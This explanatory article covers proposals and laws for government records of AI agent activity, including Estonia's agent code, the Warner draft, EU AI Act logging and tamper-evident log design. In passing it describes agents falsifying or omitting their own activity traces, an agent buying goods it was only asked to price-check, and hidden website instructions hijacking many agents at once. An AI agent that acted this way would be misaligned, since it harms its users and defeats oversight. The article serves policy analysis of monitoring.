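# Government-run logs of AI agent activity: enforcement, surveillance and national sovereignty

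## What is a government log of AI agent activity?

A government log of AI agent activity is an official, searchable record of individual actions by AI agents, kept by a government department or regulator. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, with limited supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An official could use the log to find out which agent placed an order, for whom, when and with what result. As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to run such a log, so evidence about how one would work comes mostly from proposals, logs that engineers built for other purposes, and records that states already keep about people and firms.

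### Agents and the records about them

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent acts. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which plan and carry out a task themselves. OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial agent released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, under which an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The analogy is loose because software doesn't consent in that sense, but someone still gave the instruction it acts on.

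Several companies usually stand between that person and the action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the developer, who builds the system, the deployer, who runs it and offers it to users, and the compute provider, who supplies the hardware. Suppose a patient in country B (the principal) asks an agent offered by a company in country A (the deployer) to order a medicine. The agent runs in a data centre in country D and buys from a pharmacy in country C. All four governments have some reason to want to know what happened, but no single private party saw all of it.

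Now suppose the wrong medicine arrives. An agent registry lists agents or their providers and who is responsible for them. From a registry, B's medicines regulator could learn that the company in A runs this agent and how to contact it. The regulator would learn nothing about the order, because a registry need not record any action. An activity log would record that this agent bought from this pharmacy for this principal at this time. An incident database collects only reports of harm or malfunction, so the order would appear there only if the patient, the pharmacist or the company noticed the mistake and reported it.

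The difference matters when a regulator wants to know how common a mistake is. Incident reports give the number of complaints but not the total number of orders, and a registry gives the number of agents. Only an activity log records the orders themselves, including those that nobody thought suspicious at the time.

### The 2024 proposal

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Chan and colleagues, who argued that societies would need "visibility" into agents, meaning information about who uses them, where, why and how. They examined three measures.

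An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows an agent is involved and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to a bank. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it and whether it points to one particular agent. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the user, the developers, the compute provider, the agent's goal, its permissions and any earlier incidents. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. A regulator that collected the cards would have something close to an agent registry.

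Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen, mostly by software, and flagging or blocking some of them. It does not require storing any records. Chan and colleagues contrast a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message at once, with the app's chat history. Monitoring suits clear rules such as spending caps, and it can combine signals from many agents, such as price movements that together suggest collusion. It works poorly for harms that nobody recognises until later.

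Activity logs fill that gap by preserving certain inputs and outputs for later investigation. They can range from summaries or samples to a record of everything the agent did, and more detailed logs are more expensive and more intrusive. A log may have to be kept long after the agent has stopped running, because a harm may surface later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Where several agents work together, the document makes the operator of the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates them, responsible for keeping their records coherent. That works inside one firm's system, but if the pharmacy in C answers orders with its own agent, it is hard to say who the operator is.

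Chan and colleagues propose that deployers and the firms whose services agents use keep the logs. Governments would learn from those logs and might require more detailed ones in high-risk fields, but the paper does not propose that a state store them itself. The paper's warnings apply even more strongly to a state-run log. If agents act for people in much of life, information about agents comes close to information about their users. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, since everything they do already passes through a deployer, and a government or a deployer could abuse that access.

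The paper's main remedy is to match collection and access to the risk. An official might see only totals, records without names, or records with names. Separately, the official might be able to view the whole log, run only approved searches, or request single records after showing a compelling need. The paper cites as a precedent the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, which collects identifying information on traders above a set size.

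Chan and colleagues worried most about concentrated power in cases where people run agents without a deployer, on rented or home hardware. Compute providers could watch for large deployments, but a handful of firms dominate that market, so watching their customers would mean watching much of society. Banks and shops could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. Users would then face strong pressure to choose certified deployers, however intrusive those deployers' own logging might be. Chan and colleagues suggested starting with voluntary standards and did not recommend adopting any of the measures immediately. A shorter essay by Chan, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, adds that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without knowing the inputs or outputs.

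### Who keeps the log

A log's operator is the body that accepts entries, stores them and answers queries. In a state-run log, the operator is a government department or regulator. For example, B's medicines regulator might run the servers, and the law might require the company in A to send an entry for every order it places for someone in B. The regulator could then search the log at will. In a mandated private log, the law still requires the entries, but a private body such as an industry association stores them, and officials read them on the terms the statute sets.

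In a looser arrangement, companies keep their own logs for their own reasons and the state asks for particular records. If a company refuses, the state may turn to compelled access, a legal order to hand the records over. If the agent runs on the patient's own computer, there may be no company to ask. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user's machine keep the log in such cases and treats the record as the user's right.

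Anyone can read a public log. The model already in use is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the genuine website. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), advises log operators not to impose conditions on retrieving or sharing the data. Website certificates are public anyway, but logs of AI agent activity can include private information, such as medicine orders. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes encrypting each entry so that only the agent's owner can read it. Outsiders can still check that nobody has tampered with the log, but they can also see which service signed each entry.

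The four arrangements can overlap. A state could publish the log it runs, or copy a private log so often that the private operator hardly matters. In practice, they differ in whether an official has to ask anyone before reading an entry, and whether that person can refuse.

### What an entry holds

Figuera's design has fields for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and a hash each of what the agent sent and what it got back. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash. Zhang's entries add a sequence number and a target. Neither design has a field for country, which a government would surely want. Put together, and with the parties from an agent card, the entry for the medicine order might look like this:

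| Field | Content in the medicine order | Who knows it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time of entry | Entry 3, with date and time | The log's operator |
| Agent identifier | A code for this copy of the agent | The company in A |
| Deployer | The company, country A | The company in A |
| Principal | A pseudonym for the patient, country B | The company in A |
| Place of computation | The data centre, country D | The compute provider |
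| Receiving service | The pharmacy, country C | The pharmacy |
| Action and amount | Purchase, with the price | The company and the pharmacy |
| Hash of the order | Stands for medicine, dose and address | The company and the pharmacy |
| Hash of the reply | Stands for the pharmacy's confirmation | The company and the pharmacy |
| Result | Success, error or refusal | The pharmacy |
| Signature | Identifies who vouches for the entry | The signer |

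The two hashes are computed from the action's content, and everything else here is metadata, meaning data about the action. Hashing protects the content only weakly. Someone who knows the patient's address could hash an order for each medicine on the market and look for a match, unless the sender adds a secret random number to the data before hashing it.

The last row matters because if the company in A signs, it is reporting on itself. Figuera objects that a faulty or hijacked agent can leave out, alter or invent its own traces, because the code that misbehaves also writes the record. In his design, the pharmacy signs instead, because it received the order and has no control over the agent. He concedes that services have little reason to do this, and he put adoption in 2026 at zero.

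### How a tamper-evident log works

A log is tamper-evident if outsiders who hold earlier evidence can detect a later change or deletion. Certificate Transparency achieves this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Take a log with four entries, E1 to E4, in which E3 is the medicine order:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
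      E1  E2 E3  E4
```

The operator hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. Hashing g and h together gives the root. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the right-hand side of the tree is:

c = H(0 ‖ E3), d = H(0 ‖ E4), h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), root = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)

The leading 0 or 1 (a full byte in the specification) marks whether the input is an entry or a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries, which commits the operator to those four entries in that order.

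An inclusion proof shows that one entry lies under a given root. The pharmacy has its own copy of E3, and the operator sends it two hashes, d and g. The pharmacy computes c from E3, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the signed root. The pharmacy never sees the other entries. The proof stays small because each doubling of the log adds only one hash. For a log of 10,000 entries, Zhang measured a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A billion entries would need about 30 hashes.

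A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one. Suppose the pharmacy saved the root from before E4 arrived, which was H(1 ‖ g ‖ c). The operator now sends c, d and g. The pharmacy rebuilds the old root from g and c, and the new root from all three. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had deleted E2 in the meantime, it could not produce hashes that pass both checks.

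Whoever submits an entry gets a receipt, the operator's signed promise that the log includes the entry or soon will. Certificate Transparency lets the operator promise first and add the entry within a fixed delay. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence against the operator. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a newer and stricter internet standard, requires the operator to register the entry before releasing the receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) defines a receipt format that can carry the inclusion proof, so the pharmacy can check it offline.

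An operator could still keep two trees, showing the pharmacy a log that contains the order and a court a log that does not. Every proof within each version would pass. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats their auditing, so users must still trust the operator. The usual defence is a witness, which transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) describes as an outside party that verifies that a log has only grown and then countersigns its latest state. A single witness knows only what the operator has shown it. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, users therefore look for a quorum, a minimum number of countersignatures, before they trust an inclusion proof. If everyone requires countersignatures from more than half of the same group of witnesses, two conflicting versions can both pass only if at least one witness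 signs both. An honest witness would refuse the second version because no consistency proof connects it to the first.

### What the proofs cannot show

A hash tree protects its entries whether or not they are true. If the company in A records 20 tablets when its agent bought 200, the inclusion proof for that entry is still valid. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency does not prevent dishonest parties from making statements, though it makes them accountable for what they signed. Two parties can also register conflicting statements. The pharmacy might log 200 tablets while the company logs 20, and the reader of the log would have to decide whom to believe.

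The proofs also cannot establish that every action was entered. In Figuera's example, an operator that holds twenty matching entries but returns only ten passes every check on those ten. If nobody submits an action, there is no entry to check. Zhang tries to solve this problem on a personal computer by routing the agent's actions through a small trusted program, the kernel, which writes the entries. This works against a misbehaving agent, but not against a person with full control of the machine, who can stop the kernel, edit the storage and rebuild the tree.

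A government that owns the log's servers has that kind of control. Outsiders who saved earlier roots could detect a rebuilt tree, but they would need evidence from outside the log to discover that the operator never accepted an entry. If an official searches for the medicine order and finds nothing, the official cannot tell from the hash tree whether the patient never placed it, the company never reported it, or the operator rejected it.

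## What have governments proposed or required so far?

Most government measures on AI agents create a list of agents or of the companies that offer them. Laws and drafts that also call for records of what agents did leave those records with companies or users, and officials have to ask for them. Estonia has gone furthest towards an official register of agents. A US senator has drafted a bill that would create a government register but leave activity records with users. The European Union has the most detailed logging rules, but they don't yet apply.

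### Estonia's agent code

Every Estonian resident has a personal identification code, and most use a state-backed digital identity to reach public services and sign documents. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that the country would create something similar for AI agents, an idea from the Eesti.ai advisory board he had set up. According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an "AI ID code" would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within limits that others could verify and audit. A user might let an agent view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or spend up to a set amount. The government wanted to avoid people giving an assistant access to all their rights, services and data to get one task done.

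Michal called the code "an AI personal identification code" in a post that appears in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Some foreign press took this to mean that agents would have rights, and Bloomberg put that in a headline. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, disputed that reading in *Built for Delegation* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He wrote that the plan would not make agents legal persons, but would extend to them the systems through which Estonians already prove who they are and authorise others to act for them.

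Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, took charge of the bill. Vahtras had run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. In September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) had presented a registration framework as a way to close an "accountability gap".

The draft that went out for comment in October was more modest than the June announcement. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), an individual could register an additional "agent code", which a shared register would link to that person. Authorities could check the register to find out on whose behalf an agent was acting. The initial plan would have let companies register agents too and let one person register several, while the narrower version starts with one agent per individual and no companies. The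 government would see how that worked before deciding on anything more.

Suppose the patient who ordered medicine in the earlier example lives in Estonia. The patient registers a code, and the agent gives it to the pharmacy with the order. An official who later saw the code on the order could look up the patient's name in the register, but the register would not contain the order.

It would also be incomplete by design, because the draft would let people register an agent but not require them to. A request that reaches the pharmacy without a code might come from a human, an unregistered agent, or a second agent belonging to someone who has already used their one registration. A fraudster has no reason to register. The code could therefore help an honest user show that an agent placed an order, but the pharmacy could infer very little from a missing code.

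### The objections in Estonia

The ministry allowed 12 days for comments. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the draft while other ministries kept quiet, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

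The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. Daily Baltic reports that the company sent 11 pages of comments, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. Cybernetica thought the law could be dangerous if adopted as written and advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove that it is the registered one and a way to sign what it does, both about as strong as those of an Estonian ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. An ID card uses a secret key stored inside it to produce signatures that nobody without the key can forge. A code alone only identifies the agent, and if services accepted it as proof, anyone who had seen it could copy it.

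Ansper's second point was that if a user gives broad powers to an agent with weaker security than an ID card, an attacker can target the agent instead of the card. That would weaken the strong protection Estonians have now. The risk grows with the agent's powers, so the spending caps and other limits promised in June are important for safety.

Estonia's data protection regulator raised a different doubt, about what an entry in the register could prove. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports the objection without the regulator's full reasoning, but the medicine case illustrates the difficulty. The entry would show only that the patient had registered a code. To hold the patient responsible for the order, an official would also need a signature to establish that the patient's agent sent it, and a record of permissions to establish that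 the patient had allowed the agent to buy that medicine. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, likewise identifies who authorised an action as the harder question.

*Kratt Nation*, a paper by an Estonian working group, proposes that the systems receiving an agent's actions should enforce those permissions, ComplexDiscovery reports. A bank, for example, would enforce a €50 spending cap instead of relying on the agent to respect it. The bank would have to know about the cap, and it could record each payment it allowed or refused. These records would resemble those in Figuera's design, in which the receiving service vouches for the entry, and they would be spread across every bank, shop and public office that the agent dealt with.

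Vahtras defended the bill by pointing out that people already use agents to read their email, review bank balances and buy flights, and that some hand over their credit card details to do it. Vahtras argued that these risks show why the state should regulate agents. Vahtras also said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

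That reply addresses the worry about legal personhood, though it fits poorly with the government's June promise of "official digital identities for AI agents". It does not address Ansper's objection. A code that separates people from machines has to be hard to fake and hard to leave off. A registered code also does not make it safer to give an agent a credit card number. The June plan for limited powers would help, if banks and shops enforced the limits.

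Estonia's cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the bill is meant to show whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are secure, controllable and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt. To become law, the bill must also pass a vote in the Riigikogu, the country's parliament. A separate proposal to amend the same act, described in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), would require state databases to connect to a "data tracker" that shows people when officials have looked at their data.

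### A US draft that gives the records to users

US Senator Mark Warner's proposal starts instead from competition between online services. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would give users of large online platforms the right to have an agent manage their purchases, posts and account settings there. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The user must expressly authorise this "custodial user agent", as the draft calls it, for a limited range of tasks and must be able to withdraw the authority.

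A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before any of its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognises, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certification body could not belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one.

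The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or one of its agents broke the act's rules, and platforms could turn away agents from unregistered providers. The plan for Estonia's code, as described so far, includes no comparable sanction. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that the aim is to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", which was associated with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

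The office's summary refers to registered agents, but under the draft it is providers who would have to register. A single entry could therefore cover a company with millions of agents in use. Anyone who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so a patient with an agent on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could shop on a large platform. The requirement would thus cover some of the agents without a deployer that worried Chan and colleagues.

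The draft would separately require an agent to keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user and to make them available to the user on request, except for records the user has already told it to delete. Users could not waive these duties in a contract or by accepting terms of service.

The draft does not require providers to send the action records to the FTC. It forbids an agent to share the user's data except as reasonably necessary for the service the user asked for, which leaves a provider little room to pass records to the government unprompted. The FTC would keep its ordinary investigative powers, and the draft does not change existing federal privacy and surveillance laws.

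The deletion exception protects the user's privacy but can make enforcement harder. The draft sets no minimum period for keeping records, and it doesn't require the agent to note that a deletion took place. If a user has an agent post fake reviews and then tells it to delete the records, the platform would still have the reviews, but the agent's record of the instruction would be gone. Other laws punish people who destroy evidence, but an investigator may not know that any evidence existed.

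The draft also tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to find or write standards for "auditable records" of agents' actions. It does not explain how an auditor should treat a record with deletions. One solution would be to delete an entry's content but keep its hash, so an auditor could see that the entry had existed. That might not satisfy a user who wanted the record gone.

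The draft handles chains of agents better. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission, and the second agent would take on the same duties as the first. If the patient's agent asked a different firm's agent to order the medicine, each would have to record its own part for the patient, and only the patient would have a right to see both records.

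The FTC would mostly receive information about disputes, so its records would be closer to an incident database than to an activity log. Platforms would file their security standards, report suspected breaches, and explain each decision to refuse an agent on privacy or security grounds. The public could read those explanations with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. Users, platforms and agents could also file complaints.

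The draft also sets up a working group of the FTC and other agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, to propose ways to prevent harm from agents through fraud, misuse or mistakes. The group could conceivably propose government-held records. The text is still a discussion draft without a bill number, and one of its deadlines is in brackets.

### Logging duties in the EU

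The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a status that depends mainly on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would normally qualify, but one that orders medicine from a pharmacy, as in the running example, probably would not.

For high-risk systems, the act divides the work as follows:

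- Under Article 12, the system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, spot substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The minimum is generally six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that.
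- Article 21 lets a national authority obtain access to the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

The act mostly specifies what logs should be useful for and lets developers decide which fields to record. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The act has no equivalent list for general-purpose agents, so two companies could both comply and still produce logs that an investigator would struggle to compare.

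The logs stay with companies, or with a public authority when it deploys the system. The European Commission runs a separate database in which providers register many high-risk systems. Most of it is public, but the part covering uses such as policing and border control is closed. The database describes systems and the organisations responsible for them, but does not record each action a system takes.

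These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European regulator investigating an agent in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on them, though it may have powers under other laws.

### China, Singapore and Russia

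China already has a registry and record-keeping duties under laws that cover online services in general. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Rules from 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services that can do the same. A company offering a consumer agent could fall under these rules, but its filing would cover the company and its algorithm, not what the agent did for each customer.

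China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term that covers most businesses with an online service, to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs cover network operations and security events, so they might show that an agent connected to a shop but not what it bought. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 come a little closer to requiring an activity log. If a user asks for AI-generated content without a visible label, the provider must keep a record of who received it, also for at least six months.

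Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a model governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework encourages organisations to limit what their agents can do, make specific people accountable for them, and monitor them in use. It also discusses giving agents identities that can be traced to a responsible user or department. An organisation that followed the advice might keep a registry and an activity log in-house, but it would not have to file either with the state.

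Russia's most relevant rules cover messaging. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, keeps a register of "organisers of information dissemination", which include messaging services. These services must keep records in Russia of their users' communications and give them to the security agencies when the law requires it. Russian legislators wrote the rules with people in mind, but a message that an agent sends from a user's account would generate the same records, which would not necessarily show that an agent wrote it. The Russian state could therefore learn a lot about some agents' messages without a list of agents.

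### Is there a general log yet?

None of these measures creates a general state-run log of agents' actions. Such a log would require ordinary actions across many kinds of service to be reported to a government operator, even when no one suspected a problem. The EU has the closest recording requirement, but it covers only high-risk systems, and companies keep the logs. Russia has strong rules on official access, but they apply to communications based on which service carried them, not whether an agent was involved.

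States hold records of agents that deal with the state itself. If an agent files a tax return, the tax office has the return, whether or not it knows that software sent it. Estonia's code could make such records much easier to connect. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* said that a digital ID would allow others to track, verify and audit what agents do. The register could allow this only if other databases stored the code next to each action. An official with access to several of them could then search for one code and put together a partial history of that person's agent, even if nobody had built a central log. Much would depend on which services stored the code and which databases officials could search together, and the one-line register entry doesn't determine either.

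The table separates the list of agents, providers or services from the record of what happened.

| Measure | Registry | Activity records | Who may see the activity records | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | A shared register links one agent code to each person who registers | None in the register | Not applicable; authorities can check whom an agent acts for | Cabinet approved the bill on 12 November |
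| Warner draft, US | Providers register with the FTC | The agent keeps real-time records, which the user can have deleted | The user, on request; no routine reporting to the FTC | Discussion draft |
| EU AI Act | Providers register many high-risk systems in a Commission database | Providers and deployers keep logs of high-risk systems, generally for at least six months | The company; authorities on a reasoned request | Law; logging duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
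| China's internet and AI rules | Some providers file their algorithms with the internet regulator | Companies keep network logs and some records about unlabelled AI content | The company; authorities under their legal powers | In force |
| Singapore's agent framework | None with the state | Organisations monitor their own agents | The organisation | Voluntary guidance |
| Russia's messaging rules | Messaging services appear in a state register | Services store communications records, with no separate log for agents | The service; security agencies under their legal powers | In force |

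## What can a state operator do that a private one cannot?

A law can require companies to report to a private log and punish them for missing entries, so a government does not have to run the log itself to compel reporting. Running it mainly gives the government control over the log's budget and design, and makes officials directly answerable for both. The closest example is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of US securities orders that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered and the stock exchanges own. The SEC can already search the database, but in November 2026 it proposed taking it over, mainly because of disputes about money and governance.

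### The case for a state operator

Supporters of a government role have mostly argued for smaller systems than an activity log, but many of their reasons also apply to a log. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They proposed that each country keep a confidential register of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable. Developers would have to report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. In the US, a secure office in the Commerce or Energy Department could run the register.

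A developer that gave false or inadequate information would face substantial penalties, including removal from the register. Removal would hurt the developer because the law would forbid anyone, including customers, to use an unregistered model. A similar rule for agents would require the pharmacy in the running example to turn away any agent whose deployer did not report to the log, so a deployer that stopped reporting would lose business.

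Hadfield and colleagues also argued that it is "not democratically legitimate" for companies alone to have this information, because executives answer to shareholders but their decisions affect all of society. The argument is stronger for models than for agents' actions. A model register exposes a few large companies to scrutiny, but an activity log would mostly contain what ordinary people bought, booked and wrote. Voters who want the government to know how a company trained a powerful model may not want it to know what medicine they ordered.

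A government could also compare failures across competing firms, which rarely share them with each other. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database of AI incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs its US work, said companies could find the root cause of a failure if they saw several cases of it. Sean McGregor, who launched a public AI incident database, pointed out that governments can tell passengers how safe flying is per mile because they collect the accident data.

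In one incident, an agent bought eggs when the user had only asked it to check prices. Suppose five companies each receive a few complaints like that. No company could work out from its own records how common the mistake was or whether it came from agents built on the same model, but an activity log covering all five could show both.

The Future Society wanted much less than a full log, though. It would require reports only of serious events, such as deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure, and leave near misses to voluntary reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, worried that even an incident database could burden companies, expose them to lawsuits and collect information of little use. Jeanmarie replied that taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. Thierer's worry about useless information is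 stronger for a full log, where nearly every entry describes an agent doing what its user asked.

Public funding would make the operator less dependent on the firms it watches. If deployers paid for a private log and sat on its board, they could limit what it recorded or be lenient with members that failed to report. A legislature could fund a regulator to run the log, question its officials every year and cut its budget if they misused the log. People could challenge the log in court, and voters could remove the government that created it. This assumes independent courts and competitive elections, so the case for state operation is much weaker in countries without them.

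### Which powers depend on running the log?

Most of the enforcement powers depend on the legal duty to report. The table compares a private log that the law requires with one that the state runs.

| Power | Is a law requiring a private log enough? | What state operation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Require entries in a common format | Yes | Little |
| Punish missing or false entries | Yes, if the operator has to tell the regulator about gaps | Officials can look for gaps themselves |
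| Compare competing firms | Yes, if they all report to one log | Firms no longer rely on a body that their rivals may control |
| Search without alerting a company | Only if the law gives officials direct access | Officials have direct access from the start |
| Combine entries with other official records | Only if officials can copy or query the data | The data is already in government hands |
| Decide what to collect and what to spend | Partly, through regulation | The agency decides, within limits set by the legislature |
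| Hold someone responsible for failures | Partly, because the regulator and the operator can blame each other | The agency is clearly responsible |

Punishing a missing entry is harder than the table suggests, whoever runs the log. An official cannot detect the omission from the log alone and needs a second record, such as the pharmacy's own report of the medicine sale. A law can require both the log entry and the pharmacy's report, and any operator could run software that looks for one without the other. Moving the log to a government server would not help if the pharmacy had no duty to report.

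Direct access to the log makes more difference. An official who has to ask a private operator for an entry reveals which person or company the government is interested in, and the operator may refuse or warn them. That can ruin an investigation, but it also lets someone outside government object. The same trade-off applies when the government combines the log with tax or police records, which could reveal far more about a person than the log alone.

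### Why Chan expects companies to build most of it

Alan Chan, lead author on the 2024 visibility proposal, is sceptical that governments need to build much for agents. His *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* looks at the systems and protocols that agents need to work safely, such as ways to limit their spending or identify them to websites. He expects companies to supply most of these because customers will want them. Someone choosing an agent will prefer one with a spending cap and an undo button. Websites want to block malicious agents while still selling to legitimate ones, and agent developers want those sales to go through.

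Chan thinks the case for a public operator is strongest for systemic risks, meaning failures that spread across many users or firms. In his example, several businesses manage their inventory with agents from the same AI company. An attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website, and every agent that reads the page may follow them. Customers have little reason to pay more for an agent that makes such failures less likely across the economy, so developers have little reason to invest in preventing them.

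One remedy would be to pool anonymised data on agents' behaviour from different companies and search it for signs of a large failure. Chan compares this to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Another remedy would be "circuit breakers", which halt agents in an emergency as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. Companies have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but competition may keep them from sharing enough. Outside researchers might also be unable to see the data that companies collect.

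Much of this monitoring would work without a record of each person's actions. A regulator could use hourly totals for each model and type of purchase to notice that a thousand stock-management agents had started ordering from the same fake supplier. Investigators would need individual entries to prosecute whoever planted the instructions, or to find out who ordered one particular medicine. Chan's argument is therefore a good reason for a government to collect totals, but a much weaker reason to keep a searchable history of everyone's agents.

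Chan found that government action was clearly needed only to let others check that a government ID presented by an agent is genuine. Otherwise, he recommended that governments watch for problems, for example by having consumer agencies test new agents. If private systems proved insecure, unfair or incompatible, governments could convene companies, regulate them or set up trusted institutions to provide the service. He did not think the evidence justified major intervention yet.

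He also warns that a government may lack the skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid them for fear of surveillance or censorship. If the system is voluntary, few people will sign up. If the law requires entries, people who distrust the log may move to agents that they run themselves or buy abroad. Fraudsters would do the same, and officials would find it hard to tell them from law-abiding users who value their privacy.

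### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

US securities regulators have long collected trading records by request. They used to send brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which they replaced in the late 1980s with "electronic blue sheets" that are still in use. Separate audit trails later covered Nasdaq shares and options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error, partly because their records often lacked common fields to link them.

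In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May and adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, to design the system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

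Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker sends the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange, where half of it is filled before the investor cancels the rest. Each firm reports its own part under its own order number. The CAT's software matches the number one firm sent with the number the next firm received, and gives the whole chain a single identifier. A separate customer code lets regulators follow the same investor across brokers and accounts without knowing the investor's name.

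The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and a FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, runs it. SEC staff and the exchanges' regulatory staff can search the data for regulatory purposes. The CAT is therefore a mandated private log to which a government agency has direct access. This access gives the SEC most of the investigative powers in the table above.

The CAT's main advantage for enforcement is that it records orders that never became trades. In spoofing, a trader might place large buy orders to suggest high demand, sell shares at the resulting higher price, and then cancel the buy orders. Layering is similar but spreads the fake orders over several prices. Blue sheets show only the completed sale, while the CAT also shows the cancelled orders and their timing. Investigators use it to look for both schemes.

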